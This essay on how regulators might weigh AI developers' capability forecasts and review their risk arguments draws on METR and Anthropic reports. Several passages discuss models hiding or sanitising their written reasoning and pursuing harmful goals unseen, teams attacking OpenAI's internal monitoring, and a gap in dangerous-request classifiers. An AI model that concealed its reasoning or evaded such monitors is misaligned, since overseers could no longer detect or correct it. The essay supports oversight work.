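Even at this low weight, the developer's forecast affects the one-in-ten date, which would be about 5 months away without it. The developer could gain more time by making its bias easier to predict, for example by opening its planning documents to an auditor. If that reduced the standard deviation of the bias from 6 months to 2 and left the average bias unchanged, the weight would rise to 0.44 and the one-in-ten date would be nearly 10 months away.

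That extra time would reward openness without any payment. Paying for accuracy is less promising, because the sums would be trivial compared with the value of releasing a leading model. Giving a developer's forecasts more weight makes exaggeration more profitable, so regulators would have to continue the audits.

The outside estimate may need correcting too, because trends in public models miss whatever developers have built but not released. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's 2026 investigation at Anthropic covered three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. If this makes the outside estimate 2 months too late, the regulator should start from 8 months instead of 10. The revised estimate then falls to about 10 months, and the one-in-ten date moves to about 6 months.

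### Preparing for an early arrival

A regulator that wants safeguards ready in time should plan for a date earlier than the average. Suppose having the safeguards ready before the model arrives costs €1m a month, and having the model without them causes €9m a month in expected harm. By the same reasoning as for spare grid capacity, the regulator should accept a 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, chance of being late, so the safeguards should be ready in about 7 months.

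| Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | Chance of lateness to accept | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 11.9 months |
| 3 times | 25% | 9.5 months |
| 9 times | 10% | 7.4 months |
| 99 times | 1% | 3.7 months |

If the safeguards take five months to build, the developer has to start in about two months. If it relied on its own 24-month forecast, it could wait until month 19. By then there would be about a 98% chance that the model already existed.

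The bottom row depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, and nobody has enough data to test that assumption so far from the average. A developer could also fairly object that security built a year too early may be out of date when it is needed. The regulator can partly answer that objection by stating the expected date and the deadline separately, so that nobody adds a second margin to the first.

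OpenAI's models moved from one capability level to the next in just under seven months. The company first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in hacking ability on February 5, 2026, and named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model on September 1. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the definitions of both levels. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm and needs safeguards even during development, so preparations have to be complete before the model is finished.

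This is only one interval, and OpenAI defined the levels and decided when its models had reached them. It applied the High label as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached that level, in which case the true gap was even shorter. The date OpenAI expected is not public, so the interval doesn't show whether OpenAI forecast well.

### Outside forecasts and their errors

The outside estimate could come from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. If the next tier begins at 64 hours, the horizon doubles every four months and the latest reading is "at least 16 hours", the model could be eight months (two doublings) away from the tier, or it may already have reached it. In November, Kinniment,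 Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. But no index score corresponds to a tier, and experts can read the same scores differently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own version of the index. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the rise to one unusually large training run and puts the figure at about 1.4. A tier that was 12 months away at the old pace would be about 6 months away at 1.9 times that pace and about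 9 months away at 1.4 times.

Human forecasters have tended to expect slower AI progress than occurred. The blog Astral Codex Ten writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, for example, they saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize problems that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

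Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations for the misses. AI abilities tend to rise together, so the misses may amount to one large error, much as a dozen utilities missed the same recession. Or the forecasters' usual method, which starts from historical frequencies and adjusts them slightly, may work badly for AI. A regulator should bring a panel's dates forward more if the second explanation is right. A few years of misses can't show which one is right, so it makes sense to bring the dates forward somewhat and widen the range around them.

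AI systems now make forecasts too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that an AI model matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the institute's standard test. In September the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a public dashboard on which four AI models estimate the risk of various disasters.

At its launch, the dashboard had two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Both companies have a conflict of interest, because they would benefit if regulators believed that AI was safe. That is not evidence that either company has trained its models to give low estimates. The models' probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

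The institute reports the median of the four, which protects against one biased model but not two. Suppose the models give 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, with a median of 5%. If one company made the last two and changed both answers to 1%, the median would fall to 1.5%. The institute accepts only one model from each family, but a company can have several families. A regulator could allow one model per company, or add models from developers with no case before it.

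AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten. An example of a conditional question is how a delay to one training run would change the date of the next tier. Regulators often need answers to such questions because they want to know what a rule would change.

### Reviewing a developer's risk argument

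A regulator can compare a forecast date with the outcome, but somebody has to examine the argument behind a developer's claim that its model is safe. METR examined Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of these models contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning on such tasks and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

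METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and some of the underlying data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on this reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found on rechecking that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

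That correction changed an input to the argument, and the company may have made the original mistake in good faith. METR's other objections were mostly to the argument's logic. An earlier version of its review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the final version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. One remaining objection was that a model might learn to pursue a harmful goal without writing it down, so a clean record of its reasoning would prove less than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

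METR could test Anthropic's reasoning better than the facts behind it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but could interview only one. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for its models. The university groups that check drug companies' models have a similar problem when companies do not disclose trials.

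METR also asked Anthropic which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. This is similar to finding a break-even value in a cost forecast.

The next year, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. A regulator can use that agreement in judging the risk from this model, but still has reason to give the developer's next argument less weight because the evidence for this one was poor.

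### A threshold that Anthropic said it had not reached

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In August 2026 the company said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR then studied the company's private data for 11 weeks, and its calculation from Anthropic's numbers gave 1.97, according to Rodriguez. METR's own best guess for October was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

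Anthropic's statement matched its estimate of 1.97, but the range was so wide that the estimate is hardly evidence that the true figure is below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

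A burden of proof would decide such borderline cases in advance. Suppose the developer must show with 90% confidence that the speed-up is below 2, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimate would then have to be about 1.6 or lower. This works like the safety margins in nuclear licensing, and it gives the developer a reason to measure more precisely, because with a smaller error it could meet the standard with a higher estimate.

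Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but not against showing them to a regulator that can keep them secret.

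### Where the methods fail, and possible remedies

An AI developer may reach only one new tier in a year, but it could build a forecasting record faster by predicting its next model's scores on 20 tests before training ends. METR recommended that Anthropic make more such predictions, though to improve expectations and reveal surprises, not to test honesty. The 20 results would be much weaker evidence than 20 independent ones, because one unexpectedly strong model would beat most of the predictions at once. A developer could also predict these scores honestly and still bias its forecast of the date that triggers its obligations.

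Developers also control much of what determines whether a forecast comes true. They can redefine a tier, postpone a test or delay a model. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for automated AI research. A regulator can record the tier's definition and the test when the developer makes the forecast, and score the forecast against those versions even if the developer later changes them. An outside evaluator can run the test. The date used for scoring should be when the developer has the model, as in the EU Code, rather than when the model is released.

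Delays are harder to judge. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had moved the start of a training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could verify the new one. But a regulator would not want to punish a developer for slowing down to improve security. It could ask for planned training dates in advance and record the reason for any change, so that a delay for safety doesn't count as a forecasting error.

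Evaluators also need some independence from the developer. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company that dislikes one review could refuse access for the next. Companies' control over the reviews also varies. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), though it made no redactions. In METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR cautioned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

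Pooling forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose each forecaster's date has a typical shared error of 3 months and a typical independent error of 4 months, which combine to a typical error of 5 months. Averaging five forecasts reduces this to about 3.5 months, but averaging 100 reduces it only to about 3. Adding a forecaster with a different method and no stake in the result may therefore help more than adding many similar ones. The regulator should keep its range wide enough to include the shared error, however closely the forecasters agree.

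Developers may become less candid once their forecasts have consequences. If a forecast of less than 12 months triggers expensive security work, a developer that expects the next tier in 11 months has a strong reason to report 13. The regulator can weaken this incentive by tying the duty to its combined estimate instead of the developer's forecast alone. If the developer's forecast has a weight of 0.24, adding a month to it moves the combined estimate by only about a week.

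A regulator could also offer protected disclosure. It would keep the developer's forecast date confidential and punish the concealment of relevant evidence, but not an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong. This would remove the developer's fear of embarrassment and of helping rivals. The developer would still benefit from putting off the security work, though, and the public could not check the date.

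Protected disclosure therefore needs an audit. An auditor could compare the forecast with the company's research plans, orders for computing power, security budget and statements to investors. If a company warned investors that it might imminently cross a threshold but gave the AI Office a date two years away, it would have to explain the difference. Prospectuses are useful because false statements in them carry legal risk. For this reason, even techtrenches.dev, otherwise sceptical of Anthropic's announced delay, accepts that the company did move something.

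Employees who know of an earlier internal date also need protection if they report it. METR asked whether anybody had blown the whistle over the 2025 risk report. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of relevant breaches, but this lack of complaints is reassuring only if staff feel safe making them.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Regulators can eventually check a forecast that a model will reach a tier by a certain date, but they usually can't check a forecast that AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 of 0.3% from its expert panel and 0.47% from the AI models on its dashboard. Years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence for one figure over the other, as with a reactor's clean record.

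Even very different forecasts are hard to tell apart in this way. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. The institute also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The two figures describe different events, since the institute counts the death of 10% of humanity as a catastrophe. Even if they described the same one, a future without it would be only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one, and regulators would have to wait decades for that evidence.

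A developer can't build a useful track record from its estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and a regulator shouldn't relax safeguards because a developer submits a low estimate. The regulator can instead ask the developer to break the estimate into parts that outsiders can test. Suppose a developer claims its monitoring catches 99% of dangerous actions by its models. An outside team stages 200 such actions, and the monitoring catches 180, so the miss rate is 10% instead of 1%. If the catastrophe estimate is proportional to the miss rate and its other parts are right, the risk is ten times what the developer calculated.

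Outsiders have already run similar exercises. METR's *Updates* describes one in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new weaknesses. Developers can also find faults themselves. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic changed an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

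Tests like these can't reveal a route to catastrophe that nobody has imagined, just as a reactor's risk model can't account for accidents it omits. They also don't show how the total risk changes as models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate this by asking its four AI models to assume faster progress on Epoch's index over the following six months. Their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47% into about 0.67%. A regulator can check the index score in March 2027, but the factor of 1.42 comes from conditional forecasts, which have been harder for AI systems.
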